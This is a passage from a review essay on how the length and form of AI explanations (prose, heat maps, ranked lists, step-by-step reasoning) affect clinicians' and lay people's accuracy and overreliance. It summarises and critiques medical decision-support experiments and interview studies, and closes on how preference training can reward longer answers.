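| Plus tumour location | 66.3% | 3.26 | 3.07 |
| Plus confidence within the location | 66.8% | 3.08 | 2.71 |

Clinicians were more accurate with every version of the system than without it, but they were most accurate with the two versions that explained least. Accuracy was about seven points lower with the two fuller versions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.005 and 0.009).

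Completeness bias doesn't fit these results well. Clinicians agreed slightly less with the fullest version than with the bare diagnosis (*p* = 0.048), found it harder to understand and took about 55% longer to decide. With the third version, they agreed about as much as before but were right less often. Either they accepted more of the wrong suggestions and fewer of the right ones, or the system made more mistakes on those ten images. The published results do not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so it is unclear which happened.

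Everyone also used the four versions in the same order. The clinicians had already judged 40 images when they reached the fullest explanations, so tiredness or a harder set of images would look the same as harm from extra detail. If half of the clinicians had started with the fullest version, the researchers could have distinguished between these causes.

Naiseh and colleagues (2023) varied the class of explanation instead of the amount. Their experiment appears in a systematic review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*. Naiseh's team showed 41 physicians and pharmacists an AI system's recommendations on chemotherapy prescriptions, with no explanation or with one of these:

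- A *local* explanation gives the reasons for one recommendation.
- A *global* explanation describes the system's general logic.
- A *counterfactual* explanation states what would have to be different for the recommendation to change.
- An *example-based* explanation shows similar cases.

Clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. They found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two classes of explanation, but did not think the system was more competent because of them. These results support the idea that explanations persuade clinicians, but provide little evidence about how much explanation is needed to do so.

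The researchers also noted that "long and redundant explanations make participants skip them." Skipping could reduce overreliance if clinicians then use their own judgement, or increase it if they take the presence of a long explanation as a good sign and accept the advice.

### Long answers from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave radiologists much longer texts in a randomised experiment, published in 2026 as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of the 101 American radiologists received 20 real cases, with a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image per case, and typed in a diagnosis for each.

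A control group worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

Each range in the table covers two results, one for cases with a factually correct written explanation and one for cases with an incorrect one. A radiologist "followed" the list if they gave the diagnosis ranked first.

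| Format | Average words | Advice right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Length alone can't explain how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The list and the step-by-step argument were about equally long, but radiologists given the list followed wrong advice more than twice as often as those given the argument. Radiologists given the argument followed it about as often as those given an answer a third as long.

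One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other conditions, and did not include melanoma.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses gives an illusion of completeness. They cite research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. That research suggests that people are less likely to think of missing causes when a diagram lists more causes. This is a kind of completeness bias in which the set of alternatives seems complete, rather than the evidence for one diagnosis.

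Missing diagnoses can't be the only explanation, however. The first choice on the list was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down. Radiologists followed the wrong first choice at least 63% of the time, so they must sometimes have passed over a correct diagnosis on the list.

This result is a useful warning because the clinicians in the 2015 study had asked for rival diagnoses. But the list wasn't neutral. In the example, it amounted to a long argument for the first diagnosis, which it labelled the best fit before explaining why each of the others was less likely.

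#### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch mistakes?

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers, and 9.7 points more accurate than those given lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

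That conclusion holds only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Compared with the short answers, step-by-step reasoning did not lead radiologists to reject more wrong advice. They followed correct advice somewhat more often, but they also received more of it, because the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step prompting and in 15 with the short answers. That one extra case could account for up to five of the seven percentage points.

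The researchers checked this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared, with accuracy at 90% for short answers, 96% for lists and 94% for step-by-step reasoning. They note that this second check excludes many of the cases in which the format could have mattered most. In another analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the step-by-step group's lead over the list group shrank to 3.9 points and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.325).

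The wrong diagnoses also differed between formats. The list's mistakes may have been ones that a radiologist would make unaided, in which case some of the 63–80% is agreement rather than reliance. A fair comparison would use the same wrong diagnoses in each format.

### Prose, heat maps or both

A system can explain its answer about an image in writing or with a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

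Each participant judged 80 X-rays, of which 20 came with a prose explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. They shuffled the order of the four conditions and told participants that each one used a different AI, although the same program made all the suggestions. To motivate participants, the researchers doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth.

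Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the conditions, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with only prose than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They also agreed with the AI more often when they saw only prose, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with prose and a heat map than with prose alone, so more explanation went with less overreliance, contrary to the 2015 pattern. This might be because a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a lung is easy to spot. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated worse heat maps as more useful, perhaps because those maps had helped them notice the mistake. The researchers did not find the same for prose and heat maps combined, so this explanation is tentative.

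#### True facts in support of wrong advice

Three experienced radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained, so the analysis could separate good explanations from bad ones for both right and wrong suggestions.

An explanation can contain correct information even when the suggestion is wrong, as with the list of true facts that supported a tumour diagnosis in the 22-year-old student. Such explanations did the most harm. When a wrong suggestion came with an explanation that scored relatively well for correctness, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than people who saw no explanation. An explanation full of errors can help when the suggestion is wrong, because it alerts the reader.

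A developer who makes explanations more factual without improving the diagnoses could therefore make wrong advice harder to catch. Explanations help when their quality matches the quality of the advice. When the explanations were good for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones, people who saw both prose and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation.

That benefit remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not, so the differences of six or seven points need confirmation. The 30% share of wrong suggestions is also uncertain, because the three radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, even after the researchers dropped the cases on which the radiologists contradicted each other.

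On average, participants ranked the prose-only system first of the four and the heat-map system last. They also guessed that the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the prose-only one, although the two gave equally accurate advice. A hospital that chose a system based on doctors' preferences might well pick the one that led to the most overreliance.

### Lay people and written explanations

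The largest experiment on written explanations in medicine included people with and without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to decide whether skin images showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI system, which was wrong about two of them.

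All participants saw the system's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The experiment compared forms of explanation, so it doesn't show the effect of making the written explanations longer or shorter.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
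|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The benefit and the harm increase together from row to row. Every kind of explanation seems to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right, and written explanations seem to have had the largest effect. When the AI was wrong, written explanations led to a further loss of 4.8 points compared with the bare prediction, after adjustment (*p* = 0.035). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures from the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

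The losses are larger than the gains partly because people were right about 70% of the time on their own. Their accuracy therefore had more room to fall when the AI was wrong than to rise when it was right. Their overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. Under the break-even formula from the 2015 study, if both mistakes are equally bad, the explanation is worth having with any system that is right more than about 58% of the time. With a system as accurate as this one, it is no longer worth having if accepting a wrong suggestion is more than about 3.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong suggestion that a melanoma is a harmless mole may well be that much worse.

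The written explanations applied vague criteria to ambiguous images more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the two halves of its shape did not match. Xu and colleagues consider this a mistaken use of the criteria for melanoma, but one that would sound plausible to someone without medical training. They add that the instructions they gave the language model may have made it sound more confident. Written explanations from another model, or from the same one with different instructions, might persuade people less.

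When the AI was right, lay people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. That fits the experiments in which jargon made only bad explanations more satisfying, although those experiments didn't measure choices.

### Does medical expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. The physicians looked at 12 images of skin disease and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI system was correct about 79% of the time. Without its advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the images, and the advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

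Written explanations helped physicians the least. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with a written explanation and by 25.8 points with only a prediction and its confidence, though the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.268). Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about two points at most, whatever the kind of explanation. So almost all the improvement came from the images that the AI got right, on which accuracy must have risen by roughly 27 points.

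The researchers conclude that physicians are resilient when the AI is wrong. I expect some of that resilience is real in ordinary practice, but this experiment is poorly suited to showing it, because an accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall much further. If a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway copies the AI's wrong answer, she has over-relied on the AI, but her accuracy on that image stays at zero. Measuring overreliance here would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

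The physicians and the lay people did different tasks, but 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, so these two groups can be compared more directly. Students relied more on the AI than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more often "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as answering correctly only when the AI was right.

Low accuracy distorts this measure too. Each physician saw two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and classified 11.5% of such images correctly would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong and being labeled deferential. The label therefore reflects skill as well as deference, which may be why deferential physicians were so much less accurate before they saw any advice.

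*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the persuasive effect as fading sharply, though not completely, with clinical training. The results for students and physicians are consistent with this, but also with considerable overreliance that accuracy scores can't detect.

Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI (*p* = 0.018). A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this might help even if her first diagnosis is no better.

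#### Knowing medicine and knowing the task

Kayser's participants had medical training too, but they were still worse at rejecting wrong suggestions with prose explanations than with heat maps. They were not specialist radiologists, however, so the relevant expertise may be in the particular task rather than in medicine generally.

An experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Both groups reviewed X-rays with or without marks showing what the advice was based on. The marks improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses (*p* = 0.042) but had no clear effect on the radiologists' (*p* = 0.12). This is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because one result is just under the usual 5% threshold and the other is above it. The paper's title also attributes the benefit to *correct*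 advice, so the finding doesn't show whether explanations make doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. It also concerns only the presence of an explanation, not how full it is.

The form of an explanation still affects specialists' accuracy, though. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that matched each radiologist's subspecialty, radiologists given step-by-step explanations were still more accurate than those given lists (*p* = 0.003). The general radiologists showed the same difference (*p* = 0.011). If expertise made the form of an explanation irrelevant, the gap should have narrowed among the specialists.

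### When the same explanation helps one clinician and hurts another

Group averages can also hide large differences between people with similar training. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 Oxford study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally take measurements for this, so none of them had been trained to judge age by eye.

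The clinicians judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage and saw the model's estimate in the second. In the third, they also saw earlier scans that resembled parts of the new one, as an explanation of the estimate. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding an explanation, but not the effect of its length.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 with explanations. The second fall could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

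Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and the other four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's estimates agreed with the model's 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards. Another, whose agreement fell from 97% to 69%, said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

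An estimated age is rarely simply right or wrong, so the researchers needed another way to measure reliance. They used the *weight of advice*, which compares how far a person moves with how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26 and she settles on 27, she has moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

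Relying heavily on a model is a mistake only if the model is less accurate than the clinician. Nicolson and colleagues therefore called reliance appropriate when a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than their own, or did not move towards one that was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again with no clear difference. With explanations, clinicians ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

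Some of the ten clinicians' scores would have changed on a second attempt at such a difficult task anyway, and no group repeated it without explanations for comparison. Some of the four who got worse might therefore have done so without the explanations. But the clinicians who found the explanations helpful also tended to be the ones who improved (*r* = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error), which suggests that the individual differences are not all due to chance.

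### How consistent the field is

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 papers from a March 2023 search and kept ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no clear effect, and two, including Naiseh's chemotherapy experiment, found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation.

The reviewers observed that clinicians' trust rose particularly when explanations were clear, concise and relevant to practice, and that complex or contradictory explanations could undermine it. This suggests that fuller explanations don't always increase trust. It also agrees with the breast cancer experiment, in which the fullest version was the hardest to understand.

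Ten papers are weak evidence for any rule, though. One had two physicians, another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part, and the largest was a survey of 295 physicians about whether they would use AI. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher in every paper. All ten measured trust mainly through what clinicians said or how confident they were, so the count of five to three does not measure how often they accepted wrong advice.

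The search also ended before the experiments with chest X-rays, skin images and language-model advice for radiologists. Those later studies are larger than most of the ten and distinguish right advice from wrong, but their results on more detailed explanations conflict. Radiologists accepted far more wrong advice with a list of five diagnoses than with a short answer, but a step-by-step argument about as long as the list did not increase acceptance. Doctors reading chest X-rays accepted less wrong advice when a heat map accompanied the prose. The more consistent result is that prose can make people follow an AI's advice without helping them judge it. The evidence for this is strongest for lay people and for doctors working outside their specialty.

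## Interviews, surveys and trust ratings

Researchers have asked clinicians, usually in interviews with a prototype on the screen, why they want a long explanation for one patient and none for the next. Counts of accepted and rejected advice do not show these reasons.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a system that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate, and lists three factors behind each alert. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision support tool at work, so they were mostly predicting what they would want.

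| What the clinicians asked for | Number of the 14 |
|---|---|
| Trends in vital signs and other data they could act on | 10 |
| The patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Simple, concise explanations, shown only on request | 7 |
| The system's certainty and possible biases | 6 |
| Clear graphics with little text | 5 |
| A detailed analysis of why the patient might deteriorate | 3 |

Nine of the 14 people wanted more of the patient's history and seven wanted simple, concise explanations, so at least two wanted both. These wishes are compatible if clinicians object to irrelevant information more than to long explanations. One senior nurse said that listing a long hospital stay in an alert adds little, because everyone knows it raises the risk of complications, but that changes in vital signs would be useful.

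### When clinicians want brevity

The most common reason is time. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 16 of 20 clinicians said they would not use a tool unless it was simple to use and fit into their existing records. A doctor surveyed for *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022) wrote that there isn't time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy. Another doctor wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work.

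Explanations take time to read. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, doctors took 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both prose and a heat map. Across 80 images, that adds up to about nine and a half minutes.

Simple decisions also need less explanation. Six of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed linked the need for explanations to how complex the patient or the decision was. One nurse contrasted a suggestion to move a patient to another bed with a diagnosis of pneumonia, which a doctor might confuse with chronic lung disease.

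*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) describes a test of written explanations for a model that predicts a blood-clotting disorder. The clinicians in the test were very experienced, and most found the explanations clear but very wordy. The explanations did not significantly change their trust in the model or affect their decisions, perhaps because they mostly matched what the clinicians already expected.

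Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery, preferred optional advice that did not intrude on their work, according to *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*. They suggested making explanations available after the operation as well, and one saw them as a tool for debriefing.

### When they want detail

Nine of the 20 clinicians in the study of long-term conditions said they would be more confident in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one, if the system explained its rationale. They also thought the explanation would help them discuss the choice with the patient. One doctor, considering an antidepressant for a patient on aspirin, wanted to see the risk of bleeding weighed against the risks of the alternative.

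Rahman and colleagues similarly suggest that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when the system disagreed with them or offered something new. If so, these clinicians will read explanations when they can learn the most from the system, but also when a persuasive mistake could do the most damage.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI treatment recommendations, clinicians rated cases as harder when they had AI advice and explanations. The researchers think the extra evidence led clinicians to consider more factors, particularly when the recommendation went against their own judgement. This is a more hopeful account of detailed explanations than the 2015 remarks about the software knowing best, though clinicians who find a case harder don't necessarily judge it better.

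Several studies also recommend more detail for junior staff. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) suggested giving less experienced doctors more detailed explanations, and objected that the system used the same types of argument for every case, however ambiguous. Rahman and colleagues make the same recommendation, but only two of their 14 participants mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations. They quote one of the two, a senior nurse talking about junior staff. Only three of the 14 participants were junior.

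This advice deserves some caution because junior staff, who have more to learn from an explanation, are also less able to tell when it is wrong. In the skin disease experiment, medical students relied on AI more than physicians did. Some clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* feared that a display of what other clinicians had done for similar patients would steer novices towards common errors.

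### When an explanation says too little

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of a prediction that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse. One was a chart of how much each laboratory value contributed to the predicted risk. Another described changes to the values that would alter the prediction. The third, called an anchor, was a short rule that was enough to produce the prediction. Participants found anchors too superficial and generally preferred the chart. Haas and colleagues propose a quick overview with optional detail underneath.

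Users may need information besides the reasons for the advice. Participants in the study of argumentative explanations had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They said they might not be able to trust the explanations and so would not use them in practice. This resembles the self-reliance problem in the 2015 study, where clinicians with the short list lost confidence in the system, but a longer list of symptoms would not have solved the problem for these participants.

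Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied a system that shows its uncertainty, with five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online therapy service. The system uses questionnaires to predict whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It plots a range of probabilities for each condition and lists the answers that count for and against the prediction.

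The psychologists valued both features and said that weighing evidence for and against was similar to how they reasoned themselves. A clinician in the 2015 study had asked for a similar list of opposing signs. But the psychologists would trust the system only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance.

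The interview guide may have encouraged some of these answers. One question was whether seeing how often the system had been right in similar cases would help a participant's trust, and few people would say no. The patients were also fictional, so a bad referral would have harmed no one.

Clinicians sometimes tolerate poor explanations when the advice is easy to check. In one scenario, Rahman and colleagues showed participants two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. The main factor in one matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the three factors in the other did. The discrepancy did not much concern participants, as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would still have to find out what was wrong.

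An alert prompts a clinician to look at the patient, which also checks the alert, whereas a recommended drug dose offers no such check. One doctor in the study would trust the system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. The tolerance may also depend on the scenarios, because every alert in them was correct. Participants warned that too many false alarms would destroy their trust.

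Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but it rests on predictions by people who had not yet used such a tool. If it is right, a hospital might need fuller explanations in the first months than later.

### How closely trust ratings follow behaviour

Trust is often treated as the goal in interviews, and many experiments measure it with a questionnaire. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well questionnaire answers match what people do. It had 298 participants, compared with 80 in the same team's Eurovision experiment.

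Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the records of 15 students and decided whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave them a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Half of the participants also saw the three facts that best fitted each prediction. About half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the system's.

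People who reported more trust agreed with the system more often, but the correlation was only 0.25, so trust ratings account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Among people who answered first, trust had the same correlation with how often they switched to the system's answer after a disagreement.

The correlation is probably weak partly because the test was short. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing with each prediction, luck alone would give their agreement rates over 15 cases a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 12.5 points. Much of the difference between people may therefore be noise, which no questionnaire could predict. A longer test might show a closer link between trust and reliance, so the low correlation does not prove that the two are nearly unrelated.

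The comparison between groups is a stronger warning because it averages out much of this noise. Requiring people to answer before seeing the advice made them accept significantly more wrong advice (*p* = 0.001), but it had no overall effect on reported trust. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, but they raised average trust among people who answered first (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale) and lowered it among those who saw the advice immediately (3.09 against 3.25).

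A designer who had only the questionnaire would have worried about the explanations and missed the change that affected overreliance. The questionnaire was also misleading about who was most at risk, because participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the system as much as everyone else.

The experiment can't establish whether explanations affect overreliance, because each person saw only four wrong predictions. It also compared an explanation with no explanation, rather than a fuller explanation with a briefer one.

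### Trust and responsibility as causes of overreliance

A weak link between trust and reliance could still matter if explanations raise trust. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues propose that explanations make a system seem transparent, which leads people to think it is competent and to feel that it shares responsibility for the decision. They propose that both effects make people less careful.

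The study's 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. About half also saw which features of the car had driven the AI's estimate. The original program was right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with its input data until half of its advice was wrong. The main outcome was the number of *wrong switches*, in which someone abandoned a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. People made an average of 1.0 wrong switches and 0.6 right ones, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

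After the last car, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to wrong switches. In the figures below, a value of 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency went with a rise of one standard deviation in wrong switches.

| Route from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Estimate |
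|---|---|
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Directly, with trust and responsibility held constant | −0.255 |
| Total | 0.173 |

On this reading, transparency helps people resist bad advice, but the extra trust and the shift of responsibility outweigh this benefit. The idea of shared responsibility adds to the other accounts of overreliance because it does not require anyone to misjudge the system's accuracy. A doctor might think an AI system is mediocre and still check its advice less carefully if she feels that any mistake would not be hers.

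The evidence for the whole chain is much weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, which made the system seem somewhat more transparent. But having explanations correlated only 0.10 with trust in the AI and 0.10 with responsibility. The correlation with wrong switches was 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over 12 cars. With 200 people, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.14).

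The other links are correlations between answers people gave after the task. Someone who had followed the AI many times might have called it competent and responsible to justify doing so. The direct benefit of transparency is also fragile, because it appears only when the model controls for two other ratings that are closely correlated with transparency. Without those controls, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches.

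Matschak and colleagues emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted wrong switches but not right ones. But perceived transparency had almost the same total association with wrong switches (0.173) as with right ones (0.174). People who thought they understood the AI seem to have followed it more whether it was right or wrong, much like the people who read the merely persuasive explanation in the invented example at the start.

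### A preferred middle level of complexity

Other surveys ask people to rate the explanation itself. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues studied how much complexity people value most. In early 2024, they asked 280 people online to rate explanations of a program's decisions about credit risk. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three facts about the customer, such as the size of the loan.

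The explanations also came in three forms. Plain ones listed the facts that led to the prediction, and counterfactual ones described what would have changed it. The most complex ones described how the prediction would have stayed the same even if one fact had been different, as long as another had changed too.

More than 80% of people found explanations with two or three facts understandable, compared with fewer than 75% for explanations with one fact. Two facts did slightly better than three and are the "sweet spot" in the paper's title. Counterfactual explanations, which were of middle complexity, were also the easiest form to understand.

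The share of people who thought an explanation had enough detail, however, rose with each added fact, from about 35% with one fact to 50% with two and 60% with three. The best number of facts also depended on the form of the explanation. Plain explanations became easier to understand with each added fact, while the most complex form became harder. Designers therefore can't treat two facts as a general rule, and because nobody saw more than three, the study does not show how many facts it would take before people stopped wanting more.

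The results are preliminary, and participants had no decision to make. They did rate whether each prediction was accurate, and Liedeker and colleagues report that these ratings followed a very similar pattern to the others. If people rated predictions as more accurate because the explanations contained more facts, that would be completeness bias. However, the program that made the predictions was right only 67% of the time, and the published results do not compare the ratings with whether the predictions were right.

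### Plausibility as a measure of a good explanation

Liedeker and colleagues also asked whether each explanation was plausible. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, given what they already know. Researchers can ask people to rate it, or use a program to measure how closely the explanation matches one that a human made. For example, a doctor might outline the tumour on a scan, and the program would calculate how much of the outlined area the AI's heat map covers.

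*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that developers should not use plausibility to choose or improve explanations. According to a review it cites, 68 of 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

The argument is that a wrong prediction can come with a plausible explanation. If developers choose the method that scores highest for plausibility, they will tend to make the explanations of wrong predictions more convincing too. People will trust more of the individual predictions, but they will lose a way of noticing the wrong ones, and may trust the system less overall once they discover its mistakes.

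In a hypothetical example, suppose 70 of a system's 100 suggestions are right and a doctor accepts every suggestion that has a plausible explanation.

| Explanation method | Right suggestions with a plausible explanation (of 70) | Wrong suggestions with a plausible explanation (of 30) | Plausible explanations in total | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 | 9 | 72 | 63 + 21 = 84 |
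| Chosen for plausibility | 68 | 27 | 95 | 68 + 3 = 71 |

The second method scores far higher on plausibility, but the doctor makes 13 more mistakes with it. She would do almost as well by accepting everything without reading the explanations.

The paper also challenges the use of human explanations as a standard. An AI system may reach its answer differently from a person, so an accurate account of its reasoning could look strange. An explanation that resembles a doctor's may reflect what doctors expect more than how the system works.

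The best reply is that doctors catch mistakes by judging plausibility. Haas and colleagues describe explanations as a way to do "local plausibility checking", in which clinicians compare the system's reasoning with their own knowledge and decide whether a case needs more scrutiny. The X-ray experiment supports this, since explanations full of errors helped doctors when the suggestion was wrong. In the invented example, the doctor with the original method made 84 correct decisions only because she considered plausibility.

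Both positions can be right, because the reader and the developer use plausibility for different purposes. Plausibility helps the reader as long as it varies with the quality of the advice, but a developer who maximises it removes that variation. The critique allows plausibility as an intermediate step, and suggests that developers strengthen the correlation between plausible explanations and good decisions instead of raising average plausibility. The reply also depends on the reader knowing enough to recognise an implausible explanation, which is doubtful for a layperson or a doctor outside her field.

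It is risky to design explanations around what clinicians say they like. Twelve of the 14 intensive care clinicians said they trust a system more when it agrees with their own way of thinking, which is close to asking for explanations that seem plausible. Kayser and colleagues found that doctors rated explanations classed as "convincing" the most useful, but these did not lead to the most accurate decisions.

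Stated preferences can also conflict with what the same people do. In the study of argumentative explanations, participants often ruled out other diagnoses when they wrote their own explanations, but they gave low scores to the system's explanations that did the same. They may have disliked how the system ruled out the alternatives, or they may value ruling them out more when they do it themselves.

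Interviews are better for finding out such reasons, and researchers have used them to identify needs that error rates would not reveal, such as how clinicians' needs differ between an alert and a drug dose. But interviews cannot show that meeting a need improves decisions. For instance, the intensive care clinicians wanted to see more of the patient's history. To test whether this would help them, researchers would have to include the history with some alerts and not others, add some false alarms, and count how often clinicians responded correctly to both real and false alarms.

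## How long AI models' explanations are, and whether length signals accuracy

In the quiz experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the language models produced the long explanations when nobody specified a length. Chatbot users rarely specify one either, so the length of the explanations they get depends largely on how developers trained the model. Part of that training rewards answers that people or other AI systems prefer, which can make answers longer whether or not the extra text is useful.

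### How training can reward length

Developers call this part of the training reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form it has three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a limit on how far it can drift from its original behaviour.

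A small preference in the first step can become a large one in the third. Reward models usually assume that raters' choices depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_A − score_B))

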